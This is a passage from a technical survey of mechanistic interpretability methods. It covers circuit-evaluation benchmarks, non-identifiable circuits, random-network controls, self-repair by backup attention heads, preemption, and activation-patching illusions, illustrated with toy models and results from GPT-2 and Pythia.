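The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) evaluates methods for finding circuits, rather than individual circuits. It fixes the tasks, the models and the corrupted version of every prompt, so differences in ablation no longer affect the comparison. The four tasks are choosing between two names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The benchmark uses four open models and a fifth that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

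Each method has to produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size and compute two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards methods that find components which help with the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards methods that match the model, including components that work against the right answer, and its best value is zero.

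CPR and CMD can disagree. Suppose we measure faithfulness only at circuit sizes of 0%, 50% and 100%, and join the points with straight lines. One method scores 0, 1.4 and 1, and another scores 0, 1 and 1. The first method has a CPR of 0.95 against 0.75, so it looks better. But its CMD, calculated in the same way from the distances to 1, is 0.45 against 0.25, so it matches the model less well.

On the benchmark, methods based on attribution scores and methods that learn which parts of the model to keep were best at finding circuits. A second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside an activation, and there SAE features did no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a 2025 shared task in which teams submitted competing methods.

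Both circuit scores give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with at most 10% of the model's components make up a tenth of the range of sizes, while those with more than 50% make up half. Researchers usually look for small circuits, so a method could rank well because of large circuits that nobody would use as an explanation. The scores also can't show whether a different circuit of the same size would do equally well.

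### When several circuits pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried deleting every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still had perfect accuracy.

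They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with its neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, for a total of 45,543 combinations of circuit and interpretation in a network that computes one simple function.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for where the network might implement it. They scored each possible placement by interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often copying an internal state from one input to another changes the output in the way the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

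The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more with their components, so the number of circuits they would allow is hard to predict from these experiments.

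The count of 85 also depends on a lenient criterion. A circuit only had to give the right answers, even if its output values were quite different from the full network's. It didn't have to be minimal either, so some of the 85 may differ only by connections that have no effect. Stricter criteria would exclude many of them, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the sparsest circuits.

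*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the underlying problem non-identifiability, meaning several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In the example with $P$ and $Q$, the circuits $\{P\}$, $\{Q\}$ and $\{P,Q\}$ are all perfectly faithful. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves a tie between $\{P\}$ and $\{Q\}$, and more prompts would not break it.

A different intervention can tell these circuits apart. If we set $P$ to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1. If the circuit were $\{Q\}$ alone, the output would be 0. Setting $Q$ to 1 instead rules out $\{P\}$ in the same way, so only $\{P,Q\}$ predicts both results. We could choose these interventions because we already knew where the two routes were. In a large network, different routes may operate on different inputs, and the paper describes finding interventions that separate them as an open problem.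 Until that is solved, it recommends reporting every circuit that fits, rather than only the one the search returned.

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with an untrained network into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and give each result a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. The p-value is

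$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies with } T \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 random copies of the network. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but their results on the trained network were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only at the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict the location of a place fairly well from the embeddings of its name alone, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Probes on the trained model's later layers did better than probes on random layers placed on top of the same embeddings.

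The trained networks may still contain the information despite these results. Much of it is present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so comparing a trained network with guessing also counts information that was already in its input. Comparing it with random copies measures what training added.

The paper's own experiments cover only probes. For circuits, it relies on earlier work, including that of Méloux and colleagues. A randomised copy of a language model can't do the task, so a circuit faithful to it reproduces arbitrary outputs. Finding such a circuit would show that the faithfulness score is easy to satisfy, but it wouldn't show that the trained model's circuit is wrong.

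### One copying task, 75 circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a simple copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. It should continue with the target.

The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They made four frequency bands and a control set that sampled words by their natural frequency. For each condition, they drew three fresh sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 across the five models.

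At first the circuits seemed specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared more connections than two from different bands, but the difference was small. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other bands' prompts. The last two columns group the two rarer and the two more common bands:

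| Model | Accuracy on own band | On other bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 39% | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 92% | 90% | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410M | 96% | 95% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 93% | 90% | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 88% | 86% | 92.1% | 71.7% |

On average, circuits lost only one to three percentage points on other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, because the circuits look different but perform the same function. The loss was larger in one direction, however. In the largest model, circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rare words, although the full model scores at least 92.9% on every band. The researchers attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. This is compatible with a single mechanism,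 but the circuits aren't fully interchangeable.

They also looked for a core that the circuits share. The connections that appeared in all five conditions were not enough, and in the largest model they preserved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M parameters. This is good evidence that one set of connections can do the task for all the bands.

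When the researchers added the connections specific to one band to the core shared by all five, accuracy in the largest model rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1.0. But in every model, the gain from the band-specific connections equals the whole gap between the shared core and the full circuits, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that connections unique to one band contribute almost nothing. They may have added every connection outside the core, including those that several bands share, which would make the gain on the other bands less surprising.

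They also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models above 70M parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and matching the bands made almost no difference. The effect was strongest in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the state mostly contains the answer, so this is weak evidence about how the model found it.

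### A check that the method can find real differences

A failure to find specialisation is weak evidence unless the method can detect specialisation where it exists, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, while removing MLP layers impaired recall but not copying, which shows that the two rules used different components.

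The same analysis detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. A circuit's accuracy fell from 99.9% on its own rule to 57.7% on the other. Choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give about 50%.

This is a useful control, but an easy one, because the two rules rely on entirely different kinds of component. Partial specialisation would be harder to detect. The copying experiment found a small advantage for connections on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant in all five models. The advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros instead of corrupted activations, and they suggest that the original ablation had produced it. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-zero accuracy, so any advantage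 in those models would have been hard to detect.

The study covers one family of models and mainly one task. In a smaller replication on verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger. The analysis also gives each connection a single score for the whole prompt. If two bands used the same connection at different tokens, or sent different information through it, the circuits would still transfer.

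### Unselected connections that raise the score

Circuits can also look more faithful than they are if researchers select individual connections but evaluate whole components. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and the search selects one of those connections. Evaluating whole components keeps the head's clean output for all 50, although 49 of the connections aren't in the circuit.

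Bayat Makou and colleagues took the core that appeared in all five conditions and kept every outgoing connection of its components. This raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The core is a deliberately incomplete circuit. The full circuits in the largest model already had 88% accuracy, so they could gain at most 12 points. The problem is therefore most serious for circuits that leave out a lot, and these are the circuits for which an accurate score matters most.

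### Different templates, different signals

Franco and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their ACC++ circuits for GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the order of the names, and they interpret the groups as different mechanisms.

The two studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the structure of the copying task intact, but changing the order of the names moves the answer to another position. The signals from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers mostly carry information about which position to avoid, so we should expect these signals to differ somewhat even if the model uses the same procedure for both orders.

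They also measured different things. ACC++ separates the signals that pass through a connection, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues either keep or corrupt the whole connection. A circuit could therefore transfer perfectly between two templates even if its connections carry different signals in each. That would fit both the copying results, which suggest that one group of heads and connections serves every template, and the ACC++ finding that the signals depend on the template.

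Whether to call this one mechanism or two depends on what the explanation is for. One circuit may be enough for someone deciding which heads to monitor, but someone who wants to block a particular signal needs to know that it changes with the template. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit for one template works on the other, which would be the most direct way to connect the two results. The same test would be useful for the verb-agreement circuits of Wu, Tonin and Cevher, which also split by template.

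### Whether papers should state their assumptions

Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) argue in a position paper that "validation is not identification". A faithfulness score measures what happened after an intervention. To conclude that a particular circuit is the mechanism, researchers also have to assume that no other explanation fits the result. In the example above, $\{P\}$ has perfect faithfulness, but this assumption is false because another route is also sufficient.

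Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to say so in the abstract and to name the strategy that supports the claim. They also want the main text to list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. For activation patching, the assumptions would include that the circuit covers every route to the answer and that patching doesn't activate a route the model doesn't normally use.

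They support the proposal with an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section dedicated to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partially. The two that fully separated them were both critiques of existing methods.

A follow-up covered 30 papers, with two people coding each one. Again, none had a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 gave a score in place of an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between coders. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts rarely mention such a section, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. The coders also agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement).

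The audit of ten papers is more informative, although one person coded it and the sample was not random. Its standard is also narrow. Wang and colleagues had no section on assumptions, but they looked for alternative routes, found the backup name movers and tested their circuit for completeness, which addresses the assumption more directly than stating it would.

Two findings support disclosure independently of these counts. Miller and colleagues show that readers can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing the ablation, and Méloux and colleagues show that incompatible circuits can each get a perfect score. Stating the assumptions takes little effort and lets other researchers see what to test. Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure could easily become a formality, so their requirement to test at least one assumption is probably the most valuable part of their proposal.

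### Controls

Several controls address particular doubts about a circuit:

| Control | Doubt it addresses | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits of the same size | Any circuit this large would score as well | Another well-chosen circuit does equally well |
| Held-out prompts | The circuit fits only the prompts used to find it | All the prompts share a confound |
| Repeated extraction | The circuit depends on the sample of prompts | The search makes the same mistake every time |
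| Cross-condition transfer | Circuits that look different work differently | The same connections carry different signals |

The strength of a comparison with random circuits depends on how those circuits are made. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and the circuit outperformed the random sets every time. But a random set may not link the input to the output, so it is easy to beat. The comparison is harder to pass if random circuits must form complete paths, as Shi and colleagues require when they add a path to a circuit.

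The private test set in MIB contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, but new templates would be a stronger test. Researchers should also report the spread of scores across prompts, since an average can hide many failures.

Repeating the search can show how much of a circuit is accidental. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit worked almost equally well on the others' prompts. Keeping only the connections found in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each, so repetition is feasible for models of this size but could take much more computing time for much larger ones.

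To test cross-condition transfer, researchers run each circuit on every condition's prompts and compare its accuracy on the condition it was found in with its accuracy on the others. They should report each direction of transfer separately, because averaging the two directions hid a 20-point difference in the largest Pythia model. They also need a case where the mechanisms are known to differ, such as the task with two rules, to show that the test can detect a difference.

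## When backup components hide a cause

Researchers often corrupt one component at a time and take a small effect as a sign that the component doesn't matter. This inference can fail when another component can do the same job. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 small when they removed all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

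### Either component, or both

In the earlier OR arrangement of components $P$ and $Q$, the output is 1 if either component is 1, while in an AND arrangement both must be 1. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

| | Output with OR | Output with AND |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with $P$ corrupted (noising) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
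| Corrupted run with $P$ restored (denoising) | 1 | 0 |

If $P$ and $Q$ feed an OR, noising $P$ alone has no effect because $Q$ is still 1, while denoising $P$ alone restores the whole output. If they feed an AND, noising $P$ alone destroys the output, while denoising it alone has no effect because $Q$ is still 0. The same holds for $Q$, so noising one component at a time misses both inputs to an OR, and denoising one at a time misses both inputs to an AND.

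Heimersheim and Nanda add a third component that combines the two inputs and passes on the result. Noising and denoising both detect this component. A search that noises one component at a time can therefore return a circuit that includes the combining component but none of its inputs.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the mismatch to sort a circuit's connections. They run the same search with noising and with denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to ANDs, those that only denoising finds belong to ORs, and those that both find contribute additively. Most automated methods use noising, so they tend to miss ORs. Gradient estimates can miss every branch of an OR, whereas ACDC keeps one. The sorting works only if both searches are equally strict. If the denoising search keeps too few connections, some additive ones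 will look like parts of an AND.

### Two people throwing rocks

The philosopher Ned Hall gives a harder case. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at once, either would have been enough to break it, as in the OR arrangement. But suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, so Billy's hits nothing. In this case, which philosophers call preemption, Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

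*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability also has this problem, because its causal methods compare what happened with what would have happened if a component had been different. In a toy model, let $s$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. $P$ copies $s$, $Q$ copies $s$ only if $P$ is 0, and the output is $P + Q$. In a clean run, $P$ is 1 and $Q$ is 0.

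| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 |
| Corrupt $P$ and let $Q$ respond | 1 |
| Corrupt $Q$ | 1 |
| Corrupt both | 0 |
| Corrupt $P$ and hold $Q$ at its clean value | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 |
| Restore $P$ in the corrupted run | 1 |
| Restore $Q$ in the corrupted run | 0 |

Noising finds neither component. Denoising finds $P$ but not $Q$, because the clean value of $Q$ is 0 and restoring it adds nothing. Using both methods therefore still misses a fully dormant backup. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss the backup, but noising finds the primary component only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for it.

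Mueller thinks it is not acceptable to miss a few redundant components, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundant causes, like two rocks hitting at once, in a large language model. Parallel contributions usually add up, so each has a visible effect. Preemption, by contrast, was already well documented.

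### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the intact model, four of the eight backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two favour the subject, "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups, which were already helping, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

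Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and could train the rest to compensate. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout might still contribute in GPT-2, but self-repair doesn't require it.

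McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and the second was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The drop should usually be at least as large as the direct contribution, since replacing a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

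"The Hydra Effect" found two reasons why the top answer's logit partly recovers after an attention layer is ablated. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which the paper named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers also normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that answer was missing. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

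The second response does not require a backup component. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No component has replaced the early one, although the small drop makes it look as though another component has made up 0.7 of the loss.

### How complete the repair is

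Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

For many later-layer heads in several model families, the rest of the model compensated when the head was removed, but usually only in part. The amount of this self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

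Some of the repair comes from simple rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

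Suppose the logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the divisor ratio is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, so rescaling has repaired 0.19 without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

*GIM* (2025) identifies another source of self-repair, inside the attention calculation. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so weight taken from one token goes to others. Suppose two tokens carry the same name and each has an attention score of 5, while a third, irrelevant token has a score of 0. The two name tokens together get 99.7% of the attention. If one of their scores is lowered to 0, they still get 99.3% together, so the head still copies the name.

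Rushing and Nanda also suggest that real backups might exist because many layers each refine the current guess, and several heads can copy a name if an earlier component's output indicates that one is still missing. In support, they report that the backup heads copy names in ordinary text, and that these heads start copying them on these sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers read. But some heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to have backups.

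Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on. They studied four models that judge whether a statement is true. In each, they set one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart. On their scale, $\lambda$ is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The contribution of a later component $r$ then roughly followed a straight line:

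$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

With $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, for example, the contribution is −0.3 in the intact model, 0.2 at the halfway point and 0.7 at the opposite value. The same linear rule describes the component throughout, although someone who saw only the two ends would conclude that it had started to act as a backup. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In GPT-2's two-name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a linear rule of this kind, all with negative slopes.

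This is good evidence against backups that stay idle until the damage passes some threshold, but weaker evidence against backups in general. A head that supplied exactly the missing amount would also give a straight line with a negative slope. Unlike a backup, a counterweight would oppose the answer in the intact model. The backup name movers don't seem to do this as a group, since Gong and colleagues measured a positive contribution of 0.57.

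### Causes that don't carry along a chain

Mueller's other argument is about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused the survival, because the hiker would have lived without it.

Suppose that in a network, $B$ copies $A$ and the output is $B - A$. When $A$ is 1, setting $B$ to 0 changes the output from 0 to −1, so the output depends on $B$. But if we change $A$ and let $B$ copy the new value, the output stays at 0, because the two effects of $A$ cancel. A diagram with arrows from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to the output therefore doesn't show that changing $A$ changes the output.

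If a search keeps only components that change the answer, it may drop the ones that explain how an intermediate result arises. An earlier circuit for Pythia-70M contained a feature that continues numbered lists, but no components leading into it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the answer, and found features for individual numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The resulting circuit is larger and has more irrelevant parts, such as features for numbered citations. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local causes and using more varied prompts to filter out the rest.

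### Removing the known components first

If researchers already know the primary components, they can remove them and see what becomes important. Gong and colleagues turn this into a score. Let $S$ be the primary set and $u$ a candidate:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}.$$

Each effect is measured by the squared change in the logits, weighted towards tokens to which the model assigns high probability. In the toy model of preemption, $Q$ scores 1 because removing it has an effect only once $P$ is gone. A component scores 0 if removing it has no effect, or has the same effect with or without $P$.

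With the three name movers as $S$, the score picked out the eight documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. This comparison favours the new score, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for large effects. A more informative control used other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. With these as $S$, the AUROC was only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

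Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when freezing eight random heads and 0.57 when freezing the documented backups. This is direct evidence that the selected heads carry out some of the repair. The results are weaker beyond this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method also needs a primary set to start from, and that set may omit a primary component that a good backup conceals.

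### Holding the backups still

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to avoid that requirement. They corrupt a set of components $M$ in the clean run and pin some later components $W$ to their clean values, so that these can't respond. With $y$ as the logit difference, the effect of $M$ is

$$\text{effect}(M; W) = y(x_{\text{clean}}, M_{\text{clean}}, W_{\text{clean}}) - y(x_{\text{clean}}, M_{\text{corr}}, W_{\text{clean}}).$$

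In the rock-throwing example, this means removing Suzy's throw while holding fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. The bottle then survives, so her throw counts as a cause.

In GPT-2's two-name circuit, ordinary noising gave an effect of 0.74 for the backup name movers and only 0.14 for the primary ones. Pinning reversed the order, with effects of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primaries. A researcher who relied on the ordinary scores would pick the wrong group of heads.

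Pinning can fail to reveal a cause. In a plain OR, holding $Q$ at its clean value of 1 keeps the output at 1, so $P$ still appears to do nothing. Only corrupting both together reveals their effect. Pinning too many components can also hide a cause. The S-inhibition heads work by steering the name movers' attention away from some positions, so pinning the name movers hides the S-inhibition heads' effect.

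Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many choices of $M$ and $W$:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{M,W}\left[\text{effect}(M; W)\right].$$

There are far too many sets of heads to try, so their method, JuntaLearner, learns which ones to test. Each head has an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to enter the next set. The method draws some sets, corrupts each one, and raises the numbers for heads that help produce large effects. It usually starts with large sets, which can catch a primary head together with its backup, then moves to smaller ones to separate their members. On GPT-2 small, the set size goes from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1.

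### Removal and specificity

Besides faithfulness, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a score called kill, which measures the effect of removing a circuit $C$. Kill is 1 minus the remaining score from the necessity test, except that here the other heads can compensate. A high kill score therefore means that the circuit includes enough of the backups that removing it disables the behaviour.

Removing a head that every task needs would also score well, so a second metric, net, subtracts the damage to other tasks:

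$$\text{net}(C) = \min(1, \text{kill}(C)) - \text{average over other tasks of } \max(0, \text{kill}_j(C)).$$

If a circuit scores 0.9 on its own task, and removing it lowers performance on three other tasks by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, its net score is 0.9 minus the average drop of 0.2, or 0.7.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks, including the two-name sentences, verb agreement and two-digit addition. The scores below are averages over models, tasks and circuit sizes, with small circuits weighted more heavily. MAttr also learns a ranking, but does so by corrupting everything outside the circuit.

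| Method | Removal (kill) | Faithfulness | Specificity (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and metric | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than patching heads one at a time. The tuned version has a clearer lead, but that lead is inflated because the best of dozens of runs was picked using the same score shown in the table. On GPT-2 small, the best methods were within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every test. On Llama, JuntaLearner beat all the attribution methods on average, and its slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head. On the two smaller models, it was slower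 than patching.

On Qwen3, EAP-IG was among the best methods at disabling four of the five tasks, but it kept choosing the same heads for different tasks. As a result, its net score on the specificity metric was negative on three tasks, a problem that testing removal alone would have missed.

Pinning helped less than the two-name example suggests. The single setting chosen for each model pinned no heads. Pinning every eligible head seemed to lower all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, though by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but reduced removal and faithfulness. The lower removal scores aren't very surprising, because the metric lets backups respond, and a ranking that ignores their response will tend to leave the backups out. Starting with large sets appeared to help on every model, but again by less than the uncertainty.

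### What produced the answer, and what it depends on

One could reply that the low score for the name movers was correct. Noising measures how much the answer depends on a component, and the model gives nearly the same answer without these three heads. The score is also useful to anyone hoping to stop the behaviour by removing them, because it shows that this won't work.

But the name movers do most of the copying in an ordinary run, despite their low scores. Researchers also read a low score as a sign that a component took no part in producing the answer, and they would be wrong about these heads. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect repair is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for". The choice is less troubling once we separate what produced this output from what the output depends on, just as Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though the bottle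 would have broken without it.

Researchers can find out what produced an answer by measuring direct contributions in the original run, or by corrupting a component while holding its likely backups fixed. To find out what the answer depends on, they should let the rest of the model respond, and remove components in groups as well as one at a time. A monitor for ordinary runs could reasonably track the name movers, but anyone trying to disable the behaviour has to deal with the backups too.

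Rushing and Nanda suggest that partial repair may be less of a problem for circuit searches, which only have to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out. They add that repair can be complete on narrow tasks. It is nearly complete on the two-name task, where a search with a cutoff of 0.5 would have kept the backups as a group and discarded the name movers.

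## When an intervention creates the effect it reports

Backup components can make a real cause look unimportant. The opposite error can occur when an intervention changes the output through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. The experiment then shows how the model could produce the behaviour, but not how it normally does.

### Activations that no prompt produces

An intervention can combine values that never occur together. Suppose a component's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1, and two prompts give $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Taking the first number from one prompt and the second from the other gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching single numbers this way eventually leaves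 the natural range for almost any shape. They also found that three common methods shifted activations away from their natural distribution: patching with mean differences, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and patching along learned directions.

The shift is harmless to most claims if later layers ignore it, but it can also switch on something that is inactive on every ordinary prompt. Suppose the toy model from the first section had one more neuron, which reads $B$:

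$$y = A \times C + 5\max(0,\, B-2).$$

$B$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, so the new term is zero and $B$ still has no effect on either prompt. But if we steer $B$ to 3 on the prompt where Mary gives the drink, $y$ rises from $-3$ to 2 and the answer changes from "John" to "Mary".

This experiment supports the claim that $B$ can control the answer, but not that the model uses $B$ to choose a name. Grant and colleagues likewise stress that the harm an intervention does depends on the claim being tested.

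### A patch that reads one number and changes another

Patching between two ordinary prompts can have the same problem if it copies only part of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

Two numbers are enough to show how it works. Let an activation consist of $d$ and $m$. The number $d$ is $+1$ on the first prompt and $-1$ on the second, but nothing reads it. The number $m$ is 0 on both prompts and sets the output, so $y = m$. Patching from the first prompt into the second along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

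$$a_2' = a_2 + (v^\top a_1 - v^\top a_2)\,v.$$

With $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, the first activation has component $1/\sqrt2$ along $v$ and the second has $-1/\sqrt2$. The difference is $\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1,1)$ to the second activation, which moves it from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$.

| What the patch copies into the second prompt | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
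| $d$ only | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| $m$ only | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
| The whole activation | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| The part along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| The part along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,-1)$ | −1 |

The difference along the diagonal comes entirely from $d$, but moving along the diagonal also changes $m$. The patch therefore lets a difference in $d$ affect the output through $m$, which doesn't happen in any ordinary run. Copying the whole activation has no effect because the changes along the two diagonals have opposite effects on the output and cancel.

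### The illusion in GPT-2

Real MLP layers have many directions that can serve as $d$. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output.

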